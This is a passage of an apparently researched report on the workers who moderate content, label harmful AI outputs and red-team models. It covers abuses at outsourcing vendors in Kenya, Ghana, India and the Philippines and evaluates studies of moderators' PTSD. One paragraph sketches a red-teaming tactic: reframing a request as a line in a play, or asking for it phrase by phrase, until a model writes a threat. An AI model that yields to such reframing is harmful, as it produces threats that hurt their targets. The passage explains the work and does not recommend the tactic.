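# Protecting workers who label harmful AI outputs: lessons from outsourced content moderation

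## Who reviews harmful material, and who employs them

Companies that build AI models pay people to review the worst of what those models produce. Some of these people sort violent, sexual, hateful or dangerous text and images into categories, or score a chatbot's replies. Others try to make a model misbehave so that engineers can fix the fault. The work resembles content moderation, the older job of deciding whether users' posts break a social media platform's rules. For both kinds of work, the company that needs it, the client company, mostly buys it from a vendor, an outsourcing firm or online labour platform that finds and pays the workers. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) cites a World Bank estimate of 150 to 430 million data labourers worldwide, but the estimate is too broad to show how many of them handle harmful material.

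Content moderators have done similar work for more than a decade, and medical studies, lawsuits and press investigations have documented its effects on them. Some terms from these sources need defining. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a diagnosis that requires a qualifying trauma and lasting symptoms such as intrusive memories and avoidance. Secondary trauma means trauma symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering. Moral injury is lasting guilt or shame from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's moral beliefs. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids a worker from revealing specified information. NDAs in the moderation industry often include threats of harsh penalties for speaking out, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025).

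Harmful-output labelling is the rating or categorising of harmful material that a model has produced or might produce. Anyone who commissions this work has to decide which protections to adopt, from both those that content moderators won and those they had to do without. The answer depends on what the workers do all day and who has the power to change it.

### What each worker does in a shift

Take an invented sentence: "If that dog barks again tonight, someone is going to be sorry."

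A content moderator sees a threat after another user reports it, for example in a post on a neighbourhood forum. The moderator reads the surrounding thread, checks the platform's written rule on threats, and then leaves the post up, removes it or passes it to a supervisor. In *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German development agency GIZ, workers say they have only seconds for each item, in queues of hundreds or thousands per shift. Video is harder to review quickly. A casual viewer can scroll past a disturbing clip, but a moderator has to watch to the end and "determine exactly where a policy is violated", as a former Facebook moderator said in RMIT's *The Repost* (2026).

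A data labeller attaches categories or ratings to material that developers use to train or test AI. The labeller may get a sentence in a batch of several hundred, without the thread it came from, and has to classify it as a threat, harassment or safe. The label is saved to a file and doesn't cause anyone's post to be removed. For *LionGuard* (2024), a project to build a moderation classifier for Singapore, labellers working through the vendor TicTag labelled about 80 texts in half an hour, or roughly one every 22 seconds.

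A rater is a data labeller who judges a model's answers. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for an angry note to a dog's owner, and the model drafts one version with a threat and another with a firm request. The rater reads both, scores them and explains why one is better. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) used leaked documents to describe this routine for hundreds of OpenAI contractors, who read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique a set of replies. The project aims to improve ChatGPT's answers in general, and Cox distinguishes it from OpenAI's safety reviews of users' chats. However, contractors are instructed to escalate tasks "with potential safety concerns", so someone who took the job to judge tone and helpfulness can still open a distressing conversation. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*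 describes a similarly mixed rating job at Meta, in which the worker checks AI-generated videos for inappropriate content as well as clarity and visual glitches.

A red teamer tries to make a model produce harmful output so that the fault can be fixed, which means playing a user with bad intentions. In our example, the red teamer asks the model for a note that will frighten the barking dog's owner. When the model refuses, the red teamer says that the note is a line in a play, or asks for it one phrase at a time, until the model produces the threat. The red teamer then files the prompts, the output and an explanation of what worked. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) points out that such workers must simulate harmful content as well as observe it. Real assignments can be much more disturbing than this example. Constantin (2026), in *Meta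 posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots*, relayed a WIRED investigation into a Meta project on which hundreds of contractors posed as teenagers to see how chatbots handled suicide, drugs and sex. RMIT quotes an AI trainer for Meta who spent "days on end pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile".

### How a label becomes a safety measure

Labelling starts with written categories. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its early moderation system around five: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. Most had graded subcategories, so that a threat of violence counted separately from an extremely graphic description of it. If the instructions don't make clear whether a sentence is a threat or a grumble, labellers answer differently, and their inconsistent labels make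 the model harder to train. OpenAI's team therefore held regular calibration sessions on borderline cases and rewrote the instructions where outside labellers and the company's own auditors disagreed.

Next, someone decides what the labellers will see. Harmful material is rare in ordinary traffic. In the user prompts that OpenAI sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats, so labelling at random would waste most of the effort. The team instead had an earlier version of the classifier score the traffic, then sent people a mixture of random items, items that scored as probably harmful and items with the most uncertain scores. This method, called active learning, found up to 22 times as many undesired samples as random sampling. It also gives labellers a much higher proportion of harmful material than ordinary traffic contains. When real examples of rare categories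 ran short, the team used a language model to write more, which people also had to read.

Several people then label each item. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety dataset built at the chipmaker NVIDIA with 12 annotators. They made at least three judgements per item and 86,736 in total, an average of more than 7,000 per person. Annotators could mark an ambiguous case "Needs Caution", and a majority vote decided whether an exchange was safe. They agreed about 74% of the time. Many of the replies came from an older open model that readily complied with harmful requests, so the annotators read answers that a newer commercial chatbot would often have refused to give.

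Developers use the labelled examples to train a classifier, a program that predicts the label people would have given a new piece of text. Ghosh and colleagues made theirs by further training a small language model on the majority labels. A developer can place such a classifier between the user and the main model to block dangerous requests and replies without changing the main model.

Changing the main model takes a different kind of training, usually reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare replies, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores any reply by how much raters would probably like it. Developers then adjust the main model so that its replies score higher. In the dog example, raters preferred the firm request to the threat, so the reward model gives notes like the firm request a higher score, and the chatbot gradually stops drafting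 threats.

Bad labels do damage on either route, so clients check for them. Markov and colleagues periodically flagged training items whose labels looked wrong, audited a portion of them, and had the whole flagged set relabelled if more than 30% of that portion were mislabelled. For a labeller, a quality check like this can mean looking at disturbing material a second time.

AI models now do part of the labelling. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a safety classifier, took some labels, which it describes as human-annotated, from an existing dataset. It used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to assign the harm categories and the jailbreak strategies (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). Ghosh and colleagues list the same dataset's training portion as not human-labelled, so a buyer who wants to know how many people read the material should ask for more detail than "human-annotated".

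Automation changes what people review, but they still see harmful material. For *ShieldCLIP* (2026), 20 people checked the automatic safety labels on 1,000 generated pairs of images and captions, and agreed with 86% of the caption labels and 81% of the image labels. The job was small, but about three in four pairs contained something the software had already marked as unsafe, because the researchers drew them evenly from the four combinations of safe and unsafe text and image. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) plausibly forecasts that if automated tools take over routine attacks, red teamers may be left with the fringe material that the tools miss.

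### The outsourcing office and the freelance platform

Outsourcing vendors employ their workers and have them work in an office with supervisors. One such vendor, Covalen, is in the Dublin suburb of Sandyford, and its staff work on Meta projects. On online platforms, workers are freelancers who open an account, accept the terms and take tasks when there are any. Nieman Lab reported on one such platform, Outlier, which is owned by Scale AI, a data company whose customers include OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Outlier pays by the hour for labelling training data, drafting test prompts and grading outputs.

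The table shows who usually decides what, drawing mainly on GIZ's account of the two models.

| | Outsourcing office | Freelance platform |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's status | Employee of the vendor, mostly on a short contract | Independent contractor |
| Price | Client and vendor agree a contract price; the vendor pays wages out of it | The client offers a price per task, or the platform sets a task or hourly rate |
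| Labelling rules | The client defines them; the vendor's trainers and quality auditors apply them | The client or platform writes them into the task instructions |
| Targets | The client demands speed and accuracy; the vendor's supervisors and tracking software enforce them | Task timers and accuracy scores, which can decide whether the worker gets more tasks |

Employment arrangements are often mixed. Microsoft runs an internal platform on which its own staff post small tasks for workers recruited by outside vendors. The client has a large say in every arrangement because it writes or approves the definition of good work. GIZ's researchers heard of required accuracy rates of 98% to 99%, with extra hours or dismissal for workers who fell short. Three NVIDIA annotators agreed on only three-quarters of items, and annotators who disagree that often would struggle to meet such a requirement.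 A buyer who writes this kind of requirement into a contract is deciding how a supervisor in another country will treat workers.

Platforms give the client's technical staff an even more direct role. Surge AI, a vendor, advertises that Anthropic's researchers can design and launch new jobs on its system quickly, without spending months on long guidelines, and that its workers also red-team Anthropic's models. This is marketing copy, but if researchers do launch jobs this way, the person who drafts a task may also decide whether it carries a warning. *Locating Risk* (2025) examines these task designers' choices about when and how to tell crowdworkers about the risks.

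Scale AI told the news agency AFP that it always warns workers about sensitive topics in advance and lets them stop a task whenever they choose. But a worker who has waited an unpaid hour for a task has a strong reason to keep it, however unpleasant it is. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity, found that 66% spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. The respondents worked for various contractors, and the union has its own interest in the result.

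Subcontracting also makes it hard to find out who is responsible. Du and Okolo mention Kenyan labellers on the platform Remotasks who did not know that Scale AI owned it. African participants in GIZ's consultations said that layers of subcontractors left workers unsure who answered for their wages, complaints or mental health. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism notes that technology companies can also move the jobs elsewhere when a country becomes an unfavourable place to do business.

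A client can protect workers further down the chain through its purchase contracts. In the system card (a published safety report) for its model Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic says that it works only with platforms that follow its "crowd worker wellness standards", which it sets out in its procurement contracts. ConductAtlas, a site that records such clauses, notes that the system card does not disclose what the standards contain. Anthropic has therefore accepted some responsibility for these workers, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

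### One workforce under several job titles

In practice, these jobs overlap. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 people who did moderation, data labelling or red teaming between June and August 2023, and 25 of them (37.3%) did more than one. Twenty combined moderation with labelling, one combined labelling with red teaming, and four did all three. Four of the nine red teamers did only red teaming.

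These figures do not represent the whole industry. The researchers found respondents through companies and personal referrals, and more than three-quarters were full-time employees, so the survey offers little evidence about freelancers. It also predates much of the growth in AI data work. But its results are consistent with the interviews in *Organization Matters* (2025), which found that companies often have red teamers label violent or otherwise unsettling outputs too, and send most of this labelling to large outside teams.

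Covalen employs the same mixture of workers. In April 2026 it told staff that 720 roles were at risk, according to The Journal, an Irish news site. More than 500 of them were in AI annotation, and the rest included content moderators, quality analysts and managers. In the Irish Examiner's *AI bots trained to replace humans won't keep children safe online*, a former Covalen annotator described 14 months of writing prompts and responses for Meta's AI. Meta told The Journal that it would use more advanced AI for content enforcement and rely less on outside vendors. A contract that promised counselling or shorter shifts only to "content moderators" would have left out most of the people whose jobs were at risk in Dublin.

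## What happened to moderators in Kenya, Ghana, the Philippines and India

Most of what outsiders know about moderation work in these countries comes from moderators and from the lawyers and campaigners who took up their complaints. Reporters have checked some of this information against contracts and performance reviews. The companies dispute much of it, and judges have ruled on very little of it. It therefore matters who made each claim and whether anyone has produced a document to support it.

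### Kenya: Facebook's moderators at Sama

In February 2019 Facebook, now Meta, announced its first content review centre in sub-Saharan Africa. The site was in Nairobi and the vendor was Sama, a Californian company, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks allegations against companies. Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, started the firm in 2008 to give poor people in Africa paid work instead of aid.

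The most detailed inside account is Gebrekidan's *Content moderation* (2024). Gebrekidan, a former moderator, drew on almost two years at Sama and on interviews and questionnaires with more than 15 former colleagues, identified by pseudonyms. These colleagues volunteered, and many described themselves as ill, so their accounts can't show what share of Sama's moderators suffered similarly. The accounts are more useful for understanding how the site ran, because other evidence confirms parts of them.

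Sama recruited mainly from nine African countries, including Ethiopia, Nigeria, Somalia and South Africa. Perrigo (2022) reported in *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* that the staff together spoke at least 11 African languages. Gebrekidan estimated that 1,500 people in Sama's main Nairobi office labelled data for OpenAI's ChatGPT and similar products. The Facebook team of just over 200 people worked in a second building behind the main office, which Sama said it kept secluded for safety and security.

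Accounts differ on what recruits knew in advance. One Kenyan, who heard about the job from a friend, said he was told he would be working in a call centre. A South African said the trainers described what was coming, but only slightly and carelessly. Most of the people Gebrekidan interviewed felt that the three weeks of training had misled them, because the live queue, which included child sexual abuse, killings, suicides and fatal road accidents, was far worse than the examples. One moderator recalled that new staff saw mostly pornography at first and graphic violence later. Starting gradually could be a sensible precaution if recruits knew the full range of material before they signed, but these recruits say they didn't, and some had moved to another country for the job.

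Sama ran four overlapping shifts so that the queue never stopped. In each nine-hour shift, moderators had one hour for meals and everything else, and spent the other eight logged in to Meta's own review software, which recorded what they were doing. Moderators who logged in late had to make up the minutes after work, at weekends or during their break. One of Gebrekidan's interviewees had 50 seconds for each item, which comes to 576 items over eight uninterrupted hours.

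The hours and targets are the best-documented part of the Kenyan record. TechCabal's *Facebook under fire for poor treatment of African content moderators* reports that TIME obtained several moderators' performance reviews, which measured average handling time and quality. Staff also told TIME that they worked up to nine hours a day including breaks, as Gebrekidan's shift times imply.

Another moderator, an Ethiopian former university teacher, put his limit at 60 to 70 seconds. Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, gives him the pseudonym Wabe. In January 2022 he opened a video of a massacre in Ethiopia's civil war and recognised some of the victims as people he had grown up with. He asked his supervisor for five minutes away from the screen. She refused, he said, and he walked out and cried for 20 minutes. He stayed in the job because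 he had been tortured and imprisoned in Ethiopia and could not go back. This is one man's testimony, but the risk was foreseeable because Sama needed people who understood Ethiopian languages and politics, who were likely to have friends and relatives in the war.

Sama provided breaks and counsellors. Gebrekidan's interviewees said that moderators got a 20-minute "wellness break" twice a week, which they had to request in a group chat. They said Sama cut this to once a week after TIME's first report, and they saw the cut as retaliation. They also said that the counsellors were inexperienced, and some believed that management used the counsellors to monitor staff. Only testimony supports this claim, but even if it was false, believing it would have given a distressed moderator a reason not to talk to the counsellors.

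Sama called the allegations against it "disappointing and inaccurate" and said it invested heavily in training, wellness programmes and competitive salaries. Meta said it required its partners to provide industry-leading pay, benefits and support. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media moderators’ lives are getting worse* (2025) reports both replies but quotes no figures from either company on breaks, counsellors or time per item.

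In January 2023 Sama told its moderators that Meta had ended the contract and that they would lose their jobs. Gebrekidan and the British legal campaign group Foxglove both put the number laid off at 260. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre gives "more than 180", which is close to the number who then sued. Foxglove, which supported the case, says the court ordered the moderators' contracts to remain in place. The order protected their jobs for a time but did not decide whether the work had injured them. The court was due to rule in February 2026 on two petitions covering working conditions and dismissals, but the judge postponed both rulings, according to extracts from the Resource Centre.

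In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 further redundancies in Nairobi after losing another Meta contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). By November it was winding down and selling its assets, according to a letter to its creditors cited by Perrigo (2026) in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. The same month The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan rights group, called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. It complained that outsourcing leaves injured workers pursuing the contractor while the client benefits from their work, as Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*. A contractor in liquidation, as Sama is, may have little money left to compensate them.

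### Ghana: the move to Accra

After dropping Sama, Meta gave its African moderation contract to Majorel, a Luxembourg outsourcing firm with offices in Nairobi. Former Sama moderators allege that Majorel refused to hire them. Foxglove's *Meta has transplanted Facebook content moderation to Ghana* (2025) claims that Meta then left Kenya entirely instead of honouring the court's order. The Facebook moderation hub did close, but Meta did not leave entirely, since Sama still had a Meta contract, which it lost in 2026.

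The public did not know where the work had gone for about two years, until the Guardian and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism revealed on 27 April 2025 that it was in Accra, Ghana. About 150 moderators worked there for Majorel, by then owned by the French outsourcing group Teleperformance. Wilmot and Hall (2025) reported in *Suicide attempts, sackings and a vow of silence* that Meta had refused for months to name the contractor.

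The moderators reviewed posts that users or software had flagged on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger, including videos of killings and child abuse. They told reporters about depression, anxiety, insomnia and substance abuse. One man from east Africa said the work had led him to attempt suicide. He said his employer then terminated his contract, and he has returned to his home country. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site that carried the Guardian's report, published long replies from Teleperformance and Meta, but neither company addressed his case in them.

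On most other points the two sides contradict each other directly.

| Subject | What workers or their lawyers allege | What the companies replied |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Recruits took the job on false pretences | Teleperformance: it is "fully transparent" about the content at interview, in the contract and in training, and tests recruits' resilience |
| Counselling | It was unhelpful, and no medical doctors provided it; managers passed round what workers had disclosed | Teleperformance: its counsellors are licensed, registered locally and hold master's degrees |
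| Pace and breaks | Some videos came with a 20-second target; workers needed a manager's approval to step away after a disturbing one, and managers often refused | Teleperformance: it has robust management systems and a wellbeing programme |
| Housing | Two people to a room and five to a flat, with no clean water and limited electricity | Teleperformance: safe, air-conditioned housing in an upscale district, with gyms and pools |
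| Secrecy | Workers could not tell even their families what they did | Meta: they may talk to doctors and counsellors, and to relatives about some aspects |

Both sides could be right about qualifications, because a counsellor with a master's degree in psychology is not a medical doctor. The more serious charge is that managers read what workers had confided, and the degree has no bearing on that. The two descriptions of the housing can't both be true of the same flats, and an inspection would show which is accurate. Foxglove's researcher had seen photographs of the crowded rooms, while Teleperformance offered only a description.

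The claim about pay is the best documented, because the Guardian saw contracts that combined a low base wage with performance bonuses. Workers say this system pushed them to look at more material than they could bear. Such bonuses also make a right to take breaks less useful, because a worker who stops after a bad video may earn less.

In its defence, Meta says its contracts with vendors include expectations on counselling, training and other support. eNCA's *Lawyers probe 'dire' conditions for Meta content moderators in Ghana*, a report by AFP, also includes an allegation that the employer sacked people for trying to form a union. Neither company answered AFP's questions. At the time, Foxglove and a Ghanaian law firm were preparing two possible lawsuits, so no court had tested this evidence.

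The two news organisations reported claims that conditions in Accra were worse than in Nairobi in almost every way. Foxglove's co-director, Martha Dark, called the Accra conditions the worst she had seen in six years. She has met moderators in several countries, so her opinion carries some weight, but Foxglove was also building a case and raising money for it. Nobody has compared the two sites using the same measures. The evidence does show that Meta moved the work to a new country and a new vendor, and that moderators there soon made many of the same complaints.

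### India: moderating from home

In India, some moderators work from their homes in villages. The Siasat Daily's *The Indian women who watch Internet’s worst content so AI can moderate* retells a February 2026 Guardian report about two women. One of them, Monsumi Murmu, 26, works on the veranda of her family home in the eastern state of Jharkhand, one of the few spots with a mobile signal. Each day she classifies at least 800 images and videos that software has flagged as possible violations, many of them showing violence or sexual abuse. Her decisions help train AI systems, so she is a data labeller as well as a moderator.

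If Murmu works eight hours a day, she has 36 seconds for each of 800 items. The Week's *The Indian women trawling the worst of the internet to train AI* reports a similar figure, about 800 videos a day, for annotators in general. The Siasat Daily attributes the figure to Murmu alone, and one woman's workload isn't enough to establish what is typical of the industry. Murmu slept badly for the first few months. Later the images stopped shocking her, and she described feeling "blank".

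The other woman, Raina Singh, was 24 when she took a data annotation job in the northern city of Bareilly, through a firm that worked for a global technology platform. For six months she checked short messages for signs of a scam. Her employer then moved her, without notice, to a project connected with an adult entertainment site, where she had to flag and remove child sexual abuse material. When she complained, a manager told her that she was doing God's work by keeping children safe. On a later project, she sorted pornography for hours on end. When she objected again, the company replied, "Your contract says data annotation – this is data annotation."

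Singh's case should worry anyone who buys labelling, because a worker can agree to sort scam messages and end up looking at child abuse without a change in job title or contract. Priyam Vadaliya, who researches data work, told the Guardian that Indian firms commonly hire under vague labels and that workers learn what the job involves only after they have signed and begun training. Advertisements on YouTube, Telegram and LinkedIn promote this kind of work as easy money.

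The Guardian also asked eight Indian annotation and moderation companies about support. Two said they offered psychological help, and the other six said the work was not demanding enough to require it. The sample is small, and what a company tells a reporter is weak evidence of what it provides. But the six had little reason to understate their support, so their answers are more believable than a claim to offer help would have been. Vadaliya pointed out that even where help exists, workers have to ask for it, and many people from remote or marginalised communities lack the words to describe what is happening to them.

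The University of Queensland (2025) reported on a study in which Indian moderators had low pay and little training, and rarely used mental health support, if their employer offered any. Many were new graduates who thought the job would help them start a career, and the shortage of jobs made them unlikely to complain. On some platforms, deleting a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators under time pressure tended to delete. A client that demands too fast a pace therefore gets worse labels as well as more distressed workers.

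Unlike the African accounts, The Siasat Daily's accounts of the two Indian women name neither their employers nor the client at the end of the chain, so no company has had to answer for these women's treatment. BehanBox, an Indian news site, gives an example of such a chain, in which a worker in the southern town of Chittoor might sit in an outsourcing centre, work for a start-up in Hyderabad and label data for a company in London.

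Nobody knows how many people do this work from rural India. The Week cites an estimate by the American firm Scry AI of at least 200,000 annotators in India's smaller towns and villages, supposedly about half the world's data-labelling workforce. That would put the world total near 400,000, which is hundreds of times smaller than the low end of the World Bank's estimate of data labourers, so the two estimates must measure different things.

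### The Philippines and Equidem's interviews

*Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), by the human rights group Equidem, draws on interviews with 113 moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. Equidem held the interviews between August and October 2024 and gave every worker a pseudonym. Forty-two of the interviewees worked for outsourcing firms that served Meta, 24 for firms that served ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and 17 for firms that served OpenAI. Interviews like these can establish that a practice exists but not how common it is, because the people who agree to talk to a human rights group are not a random sample of the workforce.

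Workers described days of up to 18 or 20 hours, unpaid overtime and training, pay cuts for missed targets and penalties for sick leave. Some had no written contract. Some said supervisors threatened people who took more than an hour and a half of wellbeing breaks in a week. Du and Okolo cite part of the study covering 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya, who reported 60 separate incidents of psychological harm, from panic attacks to substance dependence. One person may have reported several incidents, so fewer than 60 people may have been harmed.

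A moderator in Colombia told Equidem that a normal shift meant 700 to 1,000 cases at 7 to 12 seconds each. Equidem's investigator Eiffel Abedin repeats the quotation in IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025). But even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take only three hours and 20 minutes, so either he spent the rest of the shift on something else or the real average was longer. He may well have been describing how fast the work felt. A client can get the actual time per case from the log of its review software.

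Equidem's summaries cover the Philippines in much less detail than Kenya or Colombia. They name Manila, Bogotá and Nairobi as centres of the outsourcing business, and report that workers in the Philippines said they had faced retaliation for organising. Abedin adds that companies often send AI data labelling to the Philippines under opaque contracts that leave workers few ways to complain. The summaries don't describe any particular Manila office, its client, its shifts or what recruits were told there. They combine most of the Filipino testimony with testimony from other countries, and the study's detailed case of the labelling platform Remotasks concerns Kenya. This lack of detail is not evidence that Filipino workers had better conditions.

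Equidem sent its findings to the companies before publication. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Migrant data workers employed by third-party cos. for multinational tech firms* summarises the three replies. Meta said it required every vendor to provide 24-hour on-site support from trained practitioners. OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence to support the claims. Scale AI, which owns Remotasks, pointed to an anonymous 24-hour hotline and continuing improvements. ByteDance did not respond.

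OpenAI's reply is the only flat denial of the three. Its credibility depends on how the company investigated. A vendor's own files are unlikely to contain evidence of retaliation or unrecorded overtime, so an investigator would have to speak to workers in private. Meta and Scale AI described what should be available, but not whether workers could use it. Scale AI also mentioned the hotline to AFP in October 2025, but calling a hotline doesn't give a worker permission to stop work for ten minutes.

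### What recurs, and what depends on the place

In all four countries, moderators worked for the clients through vendors, although in Nairobi and Accra the client supplied the software and the rules. Moderators in Accra told Foxglove that each day began with an on-screen message thanking them for protecting Meta's platforms, while their managers told them to call Meta only "the client".

Workers in Kenya, Ghana and India also said that the job was worse than the one they had accepted. Some job descriptions were vague from the start. In other cases, such as Singh's, the employer changed the work afterwards. A warning at recruitment can't cover later changes, so workers need a new warning and a real chance to refuse whenever the material changes.

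Speed targets appear almost everywhere too, although the reported times range from 7 to 70 seconds. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators*, one worker says that scores from an automated system affected bonuses, schedules and contract renewals, so even a small drop could threaten his job. Pausing under such a system puts pay and job security at risk, which may explain why official support did so little for the workers who described it. In Nairobi they had to ask for a break in front of colleagues, in Accra they needed a manager's consent, and in India they had to recognise that they were unwell and seek help themselves.

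UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, based on more than forty workers in six countries, also found insecure contracts, low wages and psychological distress. It draws partly on Equidem's work, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

Many moderators in Nairobi and Accra were migrants or refugees, and they faced additional problems. Some in Nairobi relied on the job for their work permits, and in Accra the employer provided the housing, so a migrant who lost the job could also lose a home and the means to stay in the country. Some in Accra told lawyers that they had kept quiet because they feared having to return to a conflict zone. Clients wanted people who knew the languages and politics of countries at war, and those people were the most likely to recognize someone in a video.

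Murmu worked from home and did not depend on a visa or live in a shared dormitory. Annotation attracts women like her because they can earn an income without leaving home, and The Week reports that companies see women as more willing to accept home-based contract work. But Murmu had to hide what she did from her family. She feared that if they understood the job, they would make her give it up and marry, as other girls in her village had. Her employer's confidentiality rules and the risk of shame also discouraged her from talking, and she had no colleague nearby who had seen the same things. With four months left on her contract, she said that finding another job worried her more than the work itself.

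## Judging how much psychological harm the work does

Moderators in Kenya, Ghana and India have described depression, insomnia and numbness, but testimony can't show what share of moderators the job harms. Researchers and doctors have tried to measure that share, and their figures for PTSD range from 5% to 81%. The groups that produced the lowest and highest figures worked in very different conditions, but the examiners also selected and assessed them differently. Anyone who quotes a harm figure, or hears one from a vendor, needs to know who took part, how the researchers decided who was ill, and what comparison group they used.

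### When watching a screen counts as trauma

A doctor can diagnose depression without knowing what caused it, but can diagnose PTSD only if the patient has had a qualifying traumatic experience. Criterion A of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, defines which experiences qualify. Most involve living through or witnessing death, serious injury or sexual violence, but the criterion also includes "repeated or extreme exposure to aversive details" of such events. The manual's examples are first responders who collect human remains and police officers who repeatedly deal with the details of child abuse. Exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures counts only if it is part of the person's work. A moderator who watches videos of killings all week might therefore meet this part of the criterion, unlike a Facebook user who comes across one.

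To be diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a person who has gone through a qualifying trauma must also have intrusive memories, avoidance, negative changes in mood or belief, and a constant state of alarm. These symptoms must last more than a month and interfere with ordinary life. Most people who go through a trauma don't develop PTSD. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 4% do.

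Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024), in *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, describe a 35-year-old moderator with no psychiatric history who came to their Barcelona clinic after five years of reviewing material that included sexual assault and child abuse. For a year she had had daily panic attacks, nightmares and intrusive images of what she had seen. She feared intensely for her son's safety and avoided him. Therapy and an antidepressant helped only partly. Her symptoms began after she started the work and matched its content, which is good evidence that the work contributed, but we can't tell from one patient how often this happens.

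Criterion A is harder to apply to harmful-output labelling, because the manual refers to details of traumatic events and a model's description of a rape may not describe anything that happened. A labeller could have nightmares and avoid reminders of the work without qualifying for a PTSD diagnosis, and a doctor might diagnose depression or an adjustment disorder instead. A buyer who counts only PTSD cases could miss that person.

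### Questionnaires and interviews

Most surveys of moderators use symptom questionnaires. Workers rate how much each symptom has bothered them recently, and anyone whose total score is above the clinical cut-off counts as a probable case. In a diagnostic interview, a trained clinician asks what happened, whether the symptoms relate to it, how long they have lasted and what the symptoms stop the person from doing. Interviews take much longer, so researchers usually reserve them for small groups.

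A questionnaire cut-off can flag many more people than an interview would confirm, especially when the disorder is uncommon. Suppose 5 workers in a team of 100 have PTSD, and the questionnaire picks up four of them but wrongly flags one in ten of the rest. It flags 13 or 14 people in total. The other nine or ten may still be sleeping badly or struggling to concentrate, so a high score is a good reason to offer help even though it isn't a diagnosis.

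Gauthier and her colleagues, psychologists at the University of Washington, used both methods. Microsoft funded the research but, according to the paper, had no role in its design or analysis. For their first study, they emailed moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines who worked for international contractors linked to a major technology company. On average, the 166 moderators in the final sample were about 28 years old and spent three hours a day on potentially distressing material. About two-thirds had reviewed physical or sexual abuse of children.

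Forty-three of the 166 moderators (25.9%) scored above the PTSD cut-off. The paper also gives a rate of 47.8%, which divides the 43 by only the 90 moderators who reported a trauma that met Criterion A. A buyer who wants to know how many people in a moderation team probably have PTSD should use 25.9%, because the higher rate applies only to people who have reported such a trauma. The two rates are easy to confuse, and at one point the paper itself describes the 47.8% as about half "the sample".

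Even the lower figure seems to depend on giving a symptom score of zero to nearly everyone without a qualifying trauma. The 90 moderators who had one averaged 26.27, and the whole sample averaged 14.33, which is what that scoring would produce. Scoring people this way follows the logic of the diagnosis, but it hides any symptoms in those who didn't think of their work as traumatic. The figure could also be too high, because the questionnaire covered trauma from a person's whole life, and some of the 43 may have had symptoms from an assault or a car crash unrelated to moderation.

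The second study compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labelled data or provided technical support. The two groups were similar in age, education, income and working hours. Clinical interviewers assessed everyone at the start and three months later. The table shows the results of the first assessment.

| | Moderators (19) | Data labellers and support staff (26) |
|---|---|---|
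| Above the PTSD questionnaire cut-off | 5 (26.3%) | 4 or 5 |
| Current PTSD at interview | 1 (5.3%) | 0 |
| Above the depression questionnaire cut-off | 8 (42.1%) | 8 (30.8%) |
| Current mood disorder at interview | 3 (15.8%) | 0 |
| Past major depression at interview | 11 (57.9%) | 7 (26.9%) |
| Moderate or severe physical symptoms, such as headaches | 17 (89.5%) | 13 (50.0%) |
| Hazardous drinking | 2 (10.5%) | 10 (38.5%) |

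The paper gives both a count of five and a figure of 15.4% for the comparison group's PTSD scores, but 15.4% of 26 is four. The difference between the groups on this questionnaire is not statistically significant with either number.

Five moderators passed the questionnaire cut-off, but only one met the criteria for PTSD at interview. The interviewers found a qualifying trauma in only one of the 26 comparison workers, although at least 17 of the 26 had reported one on the questionnaire, so they seem to have counted only trauma from the job. Some of the other four moderators may have had symptoms from trauma outside work, and others may have had real symptoms that fell short of a diagnosis.

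The same feature weakens one of the paper's main results. In interviews, moderators' PTSD symptoms were one and a half standard deviations more severe than the comparison group's, which is normally a very large gap. Moderators averaged about 5 points out of 80, and the comparison group scored close to zero. But if interviewers rated only symptoms that came from traumatic work, people whose work contained no trauma would almost inevitably have scored that low.

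The sample was also small. One case among 19 moderators (5.3%) is statistically compatible with a true PTSD rate anywhere from below 1% to about 26%, so a vendor that quotes the 5.3% as proof that few moderators get PTSD is reading too much into one person's result.

### What the depression figures add

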